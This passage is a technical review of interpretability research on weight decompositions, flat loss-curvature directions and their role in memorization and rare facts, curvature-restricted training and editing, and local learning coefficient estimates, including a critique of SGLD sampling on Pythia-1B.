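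To check the directions in trained models, the researchers moved the weights of GPT-2 medium along each component's direction and compared the effect on the component's top inputs with the effect on random inputs. The KL divergence was on average 37 times larger on the top inputs in a film review task and 34 times larger in a task about the topics of questions. Grouping inputs by their gradients gave ratios of only 3.8 and 9.7.

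A component's meaning is harder to confirm. One component in a model that judged film reviews seemed to respond to praise for an actor or director. When the researchers rewrote its top reviews to be negative, its average coefficient W_ij fell from 0.192 to 0.014, as expected. But the coefficient was zero for several new reviews that praised actors and directors, so the pattern, though real in the top inputs, did not define the component.

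APD recovered the intended parts in three toy networks with small error. One network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and another spreads each function over several layers. Unlike K-FAC eigenvectors, APD's parts therefore need not match neurons or layers.

### How far the methods scale

Of these methods, NPEFF has run on the largest models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Matena and Raffel make this possible by using random projections to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, so they have to estimate the full weight direction from the compressed one. The Fisher matrices take the most compute. For a model with 360 million parameters, each trivia question took about 2.3 seconds on one graphics processor, so 40,000 questions take about 26 hours. These runs cover only the model's answers on particular tasks, not its predictions on general text.

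L3D has been applied only to single blocks of small models. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on stories into 100 subnetworks, with a reconstruction error of 40%. One subnetwork mattered most after "Once upon", where the model predicts "a", and another after "Thank", where it predicts "you". The researchers describe most of the 100 subnetworks as interpretable but did not score them for interpretability. The "Once upon" and "Thank" patterns are simple enough to find by sorting the gradients by the next word.

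Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 were needed for each token. Removing random amounts of the other parts raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, the loss the original model had reached after 27% of its training.

Removal did far more damage when an optimizer chose how much of each supposedly unneeded part to remove. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 25 after 160. Many tiny effects can add up to a large one if an optimizer picks them to push in the same direction, while random choices mostly cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack. Still, the parts are only approximately free to vary on the inputs where the method labels them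 unneeded.

### Dependence on coordinates

EigenDamage takes its axes directly from the eigenvectors of the activation matrix. Stretching a layer's activations and compensating in the next weights can change these axes, even though the function stays the same. LIB avoids this by whitening the activations first.

The problem for NPEFF and L3D is how they measure errors. As in Kim's experiments, rescaling changes the sizes of the gradients. If we multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10, the second layer's influence relative to the first grows by a factor of 10,000 in L3D's squared error, and by even more in NPEFF's. A decomposition with a limited number of components could then describe the second layer well and ignore the first.

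An exact factorization would remain exact under this change. The same linear transformation applies to all the gradients, so the transformed vectors h_j still reconstruct every matrix, and each input's coefficients change only by a common factor. The change therefore affects the result only through the approximation error. Kim's path normalization would correct for this kind of rescaling, but not for other changes of axes.

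Removing parts of the weights is less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. If a linear change g turns any weights θ into weights gθ that compute the same function, and P is one part of θ, then gθ − gP = g(θ − P), so removing gP from gθ gives the same function as removing P from θ. A set of parts that passes VPD's removal tests for θ therefore corresponds to a set that passes them for gθ. However, VPD also penalizes the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts, and this penalty changes with g, so training could still settle on different parts for the two networks.

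## Experiments on weight directions where the loss is flat

Experiments on memorization, training and model editing show that it is often a mistake to leave part of the weights out of an explanation just because changing that part barely raises the average loss.

### Free directions and flat directions

A free direction has no effect on any input in the data, so its average effect is accurate for every input. A flat direction has a small average effect, which can come from a tiny effect on every input or a large effect on a few.

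Moving along a direction with zero curvature can still change the loss, as in the quartic landscape. Shirodkar grades directions by the lowest order at which moving along them changes the predictions, which is infinite for a reparameterization symmetry and finite for a quartic direction.

To see what averaging can hide, suppose that a network uses one weight direction on only one input in 100,000. On that input the loss has a curvature of 10 along the direction, and on all others it has none. Another direction has a curvature of 0.001 on every input. Removing a component of size 1 raises the loss by about half the curvature:

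| | Rare direction | Common direction |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that depend on it | 1 in 100,000 | all |
| Curvature on those inputs | 10 | 0.001 |
| Average curvature | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Rise in loss on each of those inputs | 5 | 0.0005 |
| Average rise in loss | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

Ranking weight directions by average curvature puts the common direction first, although removing it has no noticeable effect on any single input. Removing the rare direction divides the probability of the correct answer by about 150 on the input that depends on it.

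The effective parameter count can also miss rare directions. If both weights can range from −1 to 1, the common direction counts as a parameter at a loss limit of ε = 10⁻⁴, but the rare one does not. The edge tests of the local interaction basis (LIB) on language models allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, which is enough to remove 2,000 rare directions if their effects add up.

### Memorized text in language models

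Language models can recite passages from their training data word for word. Each such passage matters on very few inputs, so it may correspond to a rare direction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, including Lucius Bushnaq, tested this at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

They used the 7-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose training data is public. They computed the K-FAC matrices for the feed-forward layers from about 20 million tokens, split each weight matrix into components along the K-FAC eigenvectors, and ranked the components by curvature.

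Memorized and ordinary text activated these components differently. At layer 22 of the larger model, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

The researchers then removed the flat components from two of the three weight matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. They kept the steepest components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They tested the edited model on passages that the original model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and on famous historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply.

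| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Flat components removed (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values removed (SVD) | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Trained to forget (BalancedSubnet) | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet uses a list of passages to forget to learn which weights to delete. It did much worse on the quotations, which were not on its list. The K-FAC edit doesn't need such a list, though Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

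Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the K-FAC edit raised the loss by about 0.18. Removing so many flat components at once clearly affected the average loss, even though each one may have little effect on its own.

On the larger model, the SVD edit did almost as well as K-FAC without using curvature, so the recitation results there are weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memorization. On the smaller model, K-FAC left 27.7% of the quotations intact and SVD left 39.6%, at similar perplexities.

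Exact recitation is also easily disrupted, since a model that got each token right 93% of the time would complete only about 3% of 48-token passages without an error. Some of the memorized text probably remains in the edited model, since the average length of the exact matches rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens when the researchers shifted the position of the prompts. They do not claim to have erased the text, and expect that further training could bring it back.

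### Arithmetic and rare facts

Merullo and colleagues also ran the edited 7B model on standard benchmarks. The edit damaged some abilities far more than others:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

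On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. General damage to the model doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity more but still scored 61.0%.

The original model correctly answered 78.0% of TriviaQA questions from memory, and the edited model 64.8%. With the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. Accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a rough measure, taken from an earlier OLMo model, of how often they occur in training data.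 This pattern is expected from the averaging example, since a direction that stores a rarely needed fact adds little to the average curvature.

Arithmetic is harder to explain because sums are not rare in training data. The model may have memorized many individual sums, or it may calculate with precise directions that few inputs use. Merullo and colleagues do not determine which. In either case, discarding the flat components as noise would remove part of the mechanism for arithmetic.

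Individual memorized examples tend to have high curvature, which seems to contradict these results. Merullo and colleagues explain that the loss on each example curves sharply along a different direction, so these directions look flat when averaged over examples. They write that the contributions largely cancel, but curvatures in the Fisher matrix are never negative, so they can't cancel and are instead diluted by averaging, as in the example above.

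### When the flat directions are noise

To control what the network had to memorize, Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on the result. Removing flat components from the first and last feed-forward layers cut the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the flat components mostly hurt performance here.

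Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test with the exact Fisher matrix of each layer instead of the K-FAC approximation. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a small convolutional network until it classified every training image correctly. When they kept only about 45 of the steepest directions in the first layer, the network's accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but it gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had been trained on. In the last layer, they could not separate the two kinds of image this way, however many directions they kept.

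The separation also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a network trained with 10% wrong labels, a late layer separated memorized from ordinary examples well when the researchers computed the matrix on correctly labeled images only, but the separation was much weaker when they included the wrong labels. For methods that change facts in language models, *Moir* (2026) similarly treats the choice of reference text as the choice of which changes count as small.

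Bernstein and colleagues also analyzed a linear model in which some input features carry information and others are noise. If an informative feature varies too little, its direction mixes with the noise directions, and removing them also removes the feature. With few wrong labels, the best choice was to keep every direction. Low curvature alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a weak but useful feature from noise.

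### Training inside and outside the steep directions

If a few steep directions held everything a network learns, training should be possible within them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found evidence that it is. In image classifiers with k classes, the gradient soon lay almost entirely within the space spanned by the k Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and this space changed little afterwards. For a small enough step, the drop in loss is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so they inferred that following only the part of the gradient inside this space would lower the loss nearly as fast as following the full gradient.

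In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer on small classification datasets with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Once about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steep space, they continued training in two ways. When they restricted updates to the steep space, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they instead removed the steep part of every update, training went as well as before, even though this discarded most of each update.

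A loss with two weights shows how this can happen:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x, although x contributes 0.05 to the loss and y contributes 0.125. Each small batch of data gives a slightly different gradient, which keeps pushing x away from zero, and the next steps bring it back. These corrections dominate the gradient without making progress, while y slowly shrinks and lowers the loss. When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the whole dataset, the gradient quickly left the steep space, and it returned when they switched back.

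*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same result for training in which several machines update separate copies of a network and periodically average them. Similarly, in *BSFA* (2025), scaling the part of the updates outside the steep space changed training speed markedly, while scaling the steep part hardly affected it. The steep directions still matter for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without steep updates from the start often matched ordinary SGD, but their loss frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

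These results don't show that learning happens in the flattest directions. The steep space has only as many dimensions as there are classes, so in a ten-class task everything from the eleventh-steepest direction down counts as outside it, and learning could still take place in directions of moderate curvature. The researchers call the space outside the steep directions the "bulk", but *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses that word for a different set of directions, and training confined to those directions fails.

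A direction can also matter in the finished network even if moving along it no longer improves training. The weights along a steep direction may already be near their best values, so moving them further would quickly ruin the predictions. The experiments do rule out the idea that a network learns only along its few steepest directions.

### Writing new content into flat directions

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, used flat directions to add knowledge. They computed K-FAC matrices for five feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned these layers on 3,000 new answers to factual questions, removing the part of each update that lay in steep directions.

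| Llama 3 8B | New answers given, question format | New answers given, no added context | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| Flat directions only | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% | 69.5% |

The flat directions could store thousands of new facts with little change to the model's general abilities. Computing the curvature on as few as 100 text samples was enough to preserve those abilities. So a direction can barely affect the loss on a sample of Wikipedia text and still control the answers to thousands of specific questions.

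GSM8K accuracy held up after the fine-tuning by Ikram and colleagues, whereas the edit by Merullo and colleagues reduced it by a third. One likely reason is that fine-tuning adds a change to the existing components, while the earlier edit deleted them. Recitation and recall of rare facts would be the most likely abilities to suffer, but none of the five benchmarks that Ikram and colleagues used tests them directly.

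*CurvDelta* (November 2026) proposed a stricter version for both learning and unlearning, which allows only weight changes that read a flat activation direction and write a flat output direction. Under the K-FAC approximation, a change of size s can raise the loss on the reference data by at most ½κs², where κ is the largest curvature allowed. This limit applies only to the average loss. For κ = 0.0001 and s = 1, it is 0.00005, which equals the average harm from removing the rare direction in the example above.

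### Inputs outside the data

An explanation that leaves out a free direction can fail on new inputs, as with the two pixels that matched in every training image. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay prevents this, but their argument covers only directions along which a layer's activations never vary in training. Rotating the activations to their principal axes doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so weight decay acts separately on the weights applied to each axis. If the activations never vary along an axis, no gradient opposes the decay, and those weights shrink toward zero. Variation along that axis in new inputs then doesn't affect the network's output, so an explanation can safely leave those weights out.

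The decay is slow, however. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies an unopposed weight by 0.99997, so 74% of its starting value remains after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000.

The argument also does not apply to every source of free directions. If two neurons are synchronized on the training data, weight decay favors the version of their weights with the smallest sum of squares, but this does not keep the neurons synchronized on new inputs, which may activate only one of them.

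Explanations are also usually based on a small sample of the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues computed the Jacobians for GPT-2 small from 512,000 tokens. A direction that matters on one token in ten million has about a 5% chance of mattering anywhere in a sample of that size. It may have mattered many times during training, so weight decay would not have removed it, but in the sample the weights would look free to move along it.

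Weight decay keeps shrinking unused weights, so after long training a large weight in a flat direction probably matters for some inputs. Consistent with this, Merullo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay usually separated memorized from ordinary examples more sharply in their vision transformers.

### What "irrelevant" can mean

We can always discard a reparameterization symmetry, because it doesn't change the network's output on any input. We can also discard a free direction when describing the network's behavior on the data, and often on other inputs if the network was trained long enough with weight decay.

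Changing the weights along a flat direction barely affects the average loss, but it can still matter on particular inputs. Removing flat components mostly preserved logical reasoning and reading from a source, so they can be ignored by someone who wants a smaller network or an outline of how it handles typical text. Finding out where a model stores a fact, how it adds two numbers or what it might do on a rare input requires keeping them, and rare inputs may be of most interest for safety work.

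A better test for these purposes would record a direction's largest effect on any input, or its effect on the most sensitive 0.001% of inputs, as well as its average effect. The rare direction in the example would then rank far above the common one. The test would need a great deal of data, because it can only find a direction's largest effect if the data includes the input that produces it.

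## Measurements of degeneracy in trained networks

Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) change during training and differ between parts of a network, so researchers can compare them with structure they have found in other ways.

### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC during the training of two small transformers. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters, two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. The other has about 50,000 parameters and does regression. Each input lists points on a new random linear function, and the model predicts the value at the next point.

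The researchers smoothed each LLC curve and treated its plateaus as boundaries between stages, which gave five stages per model. They then looked for changes in the models during each stage. For the language model, they found these:

| Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
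| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, after "the cat sat by the", it predicts "cat".

The regression model first learned to answer zero every time, which is the best guess without using the listed points. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and its LLC fell sharply. Many of the learned scales in its last normalization layer went to zero during this period, so the output stopped depending on many weights. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall.

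Similar stages appeared when the researchers retrained the models from other random starts. Hessian statistics did not show clear boundaries in the regression model. However, the researchers set the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them. With enough measures, such a search could find a change in almost any interval. Repeating it with randomly placed boundaries would show how often this happens.

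The theory also explains only some of the stages. According to Watanabe's formula, a Bayesian learner moves to solutions with lower loss and a higher LLC as its data grows. But the LLC fell while the language model formed its previous-token heads, and also late in the regression model's training. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these falls is an open problem. They later dropped the word "drives" from the title, and in the journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), they call the results suggestive evidence of a link between degeneracy and development.

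Cullen and colleagues report a similar match for grokking. In small networks that learn modular addition, the estimated LLC tracked when the networks began to generalize.

### One attention head at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured the 16 heads of the same language model separately by adding noise to one head's weights and keeping all other weights fixed. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much a head's weights matter for that text.

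They first sorted the heads into types by what they do. Some attend mainly to the previous token or the current one. Two heads in the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7, are induction heads. The rest are multigram heads, and removing them mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens with possible gaps between them. The researchers then used a standard clustering algorithm to group the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, and the groups matched the types.

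In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams had higher LLCs, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower ones. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify a head's weights.

The two induction heads provided a sharper test. Their LLCs on ordinary text were almost identical at the end of training, but on code the LLC of 1:6 was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that 1:6 specializes in patterns common in code. When they removed each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most, the examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters. The LLC had therefore revealed a difference between the heads that they had not known about.

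They also measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer. This text contains only simple multigrams. Partway through training, the LLCs on this text began to fall below the LLCs on ordinary text, including for the multigram heads in the first layer. The researchers took this as evidence for a new circuit, in which heads in both layers work together on more complex multigrams.

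Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so Wang and colleagues do not claim that their estimates are accurate. They only expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly.

### Susceptibilities

A head's LLC is a single number for a whole collection of text. A susceptibility, which Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a number for one head and one token in its context. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it as

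χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

ΔL is the rise in the average loss when noise changes the head's weights, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss over all tokens. Cov is the covariance over many random changes to the head's weights. If these changes consistently raise the token's loss more than the average loss, the susceptibility is negative, which means that giving the token more weight in training would constrain the head's weights more tightly.

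Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Baker and colleagues arranged them in a matrix with a row for each head and a column for each token, and applied a singular value decomposition. Each pair of singular vectors links a pattern in the text to a pattern among the heads. In the 3-million-parameter model, the second pair linked repeated sequences to the induction heads and the previous-token heads that work with them.

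Wang and Murfet cite a result for a larger model by Gordon and colleagues, who grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M. Half of the groups matched sparse autoencoder features of Pythia-70M. The models differ in size, so it isn't clear how much of the mismatch comes from the difference in methods.

Researchers have since used LLC estimates or susceptibilities on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). At that scale, though, nobody had an independently identified mechanism to compare the results with.

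### Using susceptibilities to choose training data

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the training data would affect a network's heads. Wang and Murfet reverse this calculation with the pseudoinverse of the susceptibility matrix. They choose the change they want in the heads and compute which tokens should count more or less in training.

In their first experiment, they retrained the 3-million-parameter language model with different weights on the tokens that the second singular pair links to the induction heads. They trained four models at each weight. With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. With a weight of two or four, the heads formed earlier and became stronger. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, and those with a weight of four often had three. The calculation predicts this, but we would expect extra training on repeated sequences to have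 that effect anyway. Giving the same weights to repeated sequences chosen by a simple rule would show whether susceptibilities add anything beyond that rule.

In their second experiment, which is harder to explain away, small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data contained no sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the parentheses. Testing it on the excluded sequences shows which rule it learned, because a model that checks the nesting rejects nearly all of them, while one that counts accepts them.

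If both solutions have zero loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution but not the other. They found two kinds and trained 100 new models on data enriched with each:

| Training data | Average share of missing sequences rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With extra sequences like "(())))", nested except for two closing parentheses at the end | 0.4% |
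| With extra sequences like "))(())", nearly equal in number but often in the wrong order | 50% |

The sequences in the second row raised the LLC of models that check the nesting and barely affected the others, as intended. All 100 new models learned to count. The sequences in the third row were meant to raise the LLC of models that count, but they lowered the LLC of all the models, most of all those that check the nesting. More models did learn to check the nesting, but not for the reason the researchers had planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes tiny ones.

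A simpler possible explanation is that examples like "))(())" favor checking the nesting whatever happens to the LLC. A model that checks the order can reject this sequence at the first symbol, while a model that counts has to notice a small difference in the totals. Still, the measured LLCs moved in the direction that matches the result in both cases.

### A circuit found without geometry

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues made the missing comparison at a larger scale, using the language model Pythia-1B. Its developers published 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and a feed-forward layer, for a total of 144 components.

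The task is to close nested brackets of four types. For example, after "( [ ]", the next closing bracket has to be ")". The right answer depends on the stack of brackets that are still open, so researchers know which quantities a correct method needs. Pythia-1B ranked the correct closing bracket first among all tokens at 59.5% of the scored positions. In most of its errors, it predicted another opening bracket, which is usually allowed. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

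Ji and colleagues identified the circuit by removing components, restoring them and tracing what each one passes on, without using any measure of degeneracy. They assigned 26 components to five stages: encoding the token, updating the stack, reading the type of bracket needed, converting it to a closing bracket, and writing the answer. They tested this by removing a 24-dimensional subspace that represents the stack from the outputs of the components that update the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

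### Counting the constrained directions

Ji and colleagues changed the weights of one component at a time and measured the behavioral loss with the KL divergence, counting only the bracket positions. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this loss.

They also limited how far the weights could move. They accepted a change only if the predictions stayed nearly the same and no weight matrix moved by more than half its typical size. Within this region the loss is almost perfectly quadratic, so the Fisher matrix determines the LLC estimate:

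q = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

The sum runs over the eigenvalues μ of the component's Fisher matrix. The number τ is the strength of the loss in the sampling formula, called nβ earlier, and r is the distance that weights may wander, as a fraction of their typical size. A direction contributes almost ½ if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if it is far below:

| Curvature μ | τr² = 1 | τr² = 100 | τr² = 10,000 |
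|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When τr² is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), so steep directions add more than shallow ones. When τr² is large, the estimate counts directions. In Pythia-1B, it never settled at a fixed count because there is no gap between the large and small eigenvalues.

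Each head in this model has about 2.1 million weights. Combining the medians that Ji and colleagues report gives a typical head roughly 4,000 effective parameters at τr² = 10⁶ and roughly 240,000 at 10⁸, so this count depends as strongly on the loss limit as it did in the small examples. Changing the axes between the value and output matrices accounts for 65,536 free directions, or 3% of the head's weights, so most of the freedom on these inputs must have other sources. Much of that freedom may disappear on a wider range of text.

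The LLC's intended advantage over the Hessian, counting quartic directions correctly, made almost no difference in these measurements. At τr² = 10⁴, everything beyond the quadratic part changed the LLC estimate by about 0.03%.

### Geometry and causal effects over training

To compare these numbers with the components' roles, Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero at every checkpoint and measured how much the predictions changed, which they call the ablation effect. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between the LLC estimate and the ablation effect across the 144 components was 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

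The main test was whether a component's Fisher trace and ablation effect change together during training. For each component, the researchers ranked the changes in both quantities between consecutive checkpoints, removed what the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could predict, and correlated the remainders. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components.

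Most of this agreement came from a trend that all components share. A component's Fisher trace correlated almost as well with the median ablation effect of the whole model as with its own ablation effect. The table compares the Fisher trace with two other measures.

| Measure of a component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
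| Count of directions (τr² = 10⁶) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The gain Fisher is the curvature of the loss when we scale a component's whole output up or down. It is specific to the component, but measuring it is nearly the same experiment as ablation, which scales the output to zero. Its high correlation is therefore not much evidence that weight geometry reveals a component's role.

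The count of directions is the fairest test of the LLC as a measure of complexity, and the LLC failed it on the components whose roles are known. The correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. Suppose an output is s·w, where the trained weight w is 1. Doubling s makes the effect of removing w four times as large, but w still counts as one parameter.

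A component's geometry can also change when its own weights do not. Ji and colleagues swapped parts of the model between checkpoints to find the source of changes in the Fisher trace. The weights after a component accounted for 44% of the change, those before it for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. The LLC curve of a single head, like those that Wang and colleagues clustered, may therefore partly reflect what the rest of the network learns.

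Fisher traces can also miss the joint importance of redundant parts. The eight heads in the first layer all encode the token. At step 32,000, removing all eight together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the reductions from removing each head separately summed to only 0.08. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03).

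Measuring one part at a time can miss this. Suppose the output is a + b − ab and the weights a and b are both 1. If a stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, and vice versa. Each weight looks completely free on its own, but changing both alters the output. The squared error is u²v², where u and v are the weights' distances from 1, which gives the cross-shaped landscape from the theory.

The results also depend on how we measure the size of a change to the weights. When Ji and colleagues gave every weight the same amount of noise, instead of scaling it to the size of each matrix, the final correlation with ablation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on the bracket task and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. The two tests also differed in the overall amount of noise, so the scaling may not explain all of the increase.

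### When the sampler leaves the neighborhood

Ji and colleagues also tested SGLD, the usual sampler for LLC estimates, on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, with two runs per setting. In the table, γ is how strongly the sampler is pulled toward the trained weights.

| SGLD setting | Median movement, in multiples of typical weight size | Runs that kept the predictions nearly the same | Loss of the whole model (1.38 before sampling) |
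|---|---|---|---|
| Their first settings, with a very weak pull | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard settings, γ = 100, small steps | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard settings, γ = 100, larger steps | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very strong pull, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

With the first settings, the noise destroyed the model, leaving it with a loss of 10.56, close to the 10.83 that uniform guessing among Pythia's 50,304 tokens would give. With the standard settings and small steps, the sampler moved the weights by three times their typical size and trained the model on the test batch, so the loss fell below its starting value. Most of the resulting LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

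Running the sampler for longer would not help. A typical weight in these matrices is about 0.02. With γ = 100, a weight that the loss does not constrain has a standard deviation of 0.1, about four times the size of a typical weight. To keep the movement to 5% of a typical weight, γ has to be about 700,000. The pull is then much stronger than the loss, and the sampler returns mostly Gaussian noise whose size the pull sets. When γ is this large, the estimate in the formula above is proportional to the Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues used a more careful sampler that stayed near the trained weights, and its estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997.

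An LLC estimate can rise simply because the trained model's loss falls. The estimate is proportional to the gap between the sampled loss and the trained model's loss, and the sampled loss hardly changes if the noise ruins the model about equally at every checkpoint. In the first sweep over Pythia-1B, the estimate for the whole model had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. On the four-bracket task, a constant sampled loss explained 92% of the estimate's variance over all of training, but only 49% after step 2,000.

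Earlier LLC values for models of this size may therefore not measure the number of effective parameters. To interpret them as such a measure, researchers would also have to report how far the sampler moved the weights and how much the predictions changed. Susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling, so they need the same check.

The estimates from distant weights did contain some information, since they rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46. None of the local measures showed this relationship. From one checkpoint to the next, however, the correlation was only 0.02. Such estimates may indicate how sensitive a model is to large disturbances, which is a different property from degeneracy around its trained weights.

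This criticism applies less to the results for the smaller models. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates once the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough. In their regression model, the LLC fell while performance on typical inputs was still improving, which would not happen if the curve merely mirrored the loss. But estimates can be stable even when the sampler is far from the trained weights. Ji and colleagues tested one model on one synthetic task, so their checks would have to be repeated on the 3-million-parameter model. If the sampler stays close to the trained weights there, one could also test whether the Fisher trace alone separates the head types.
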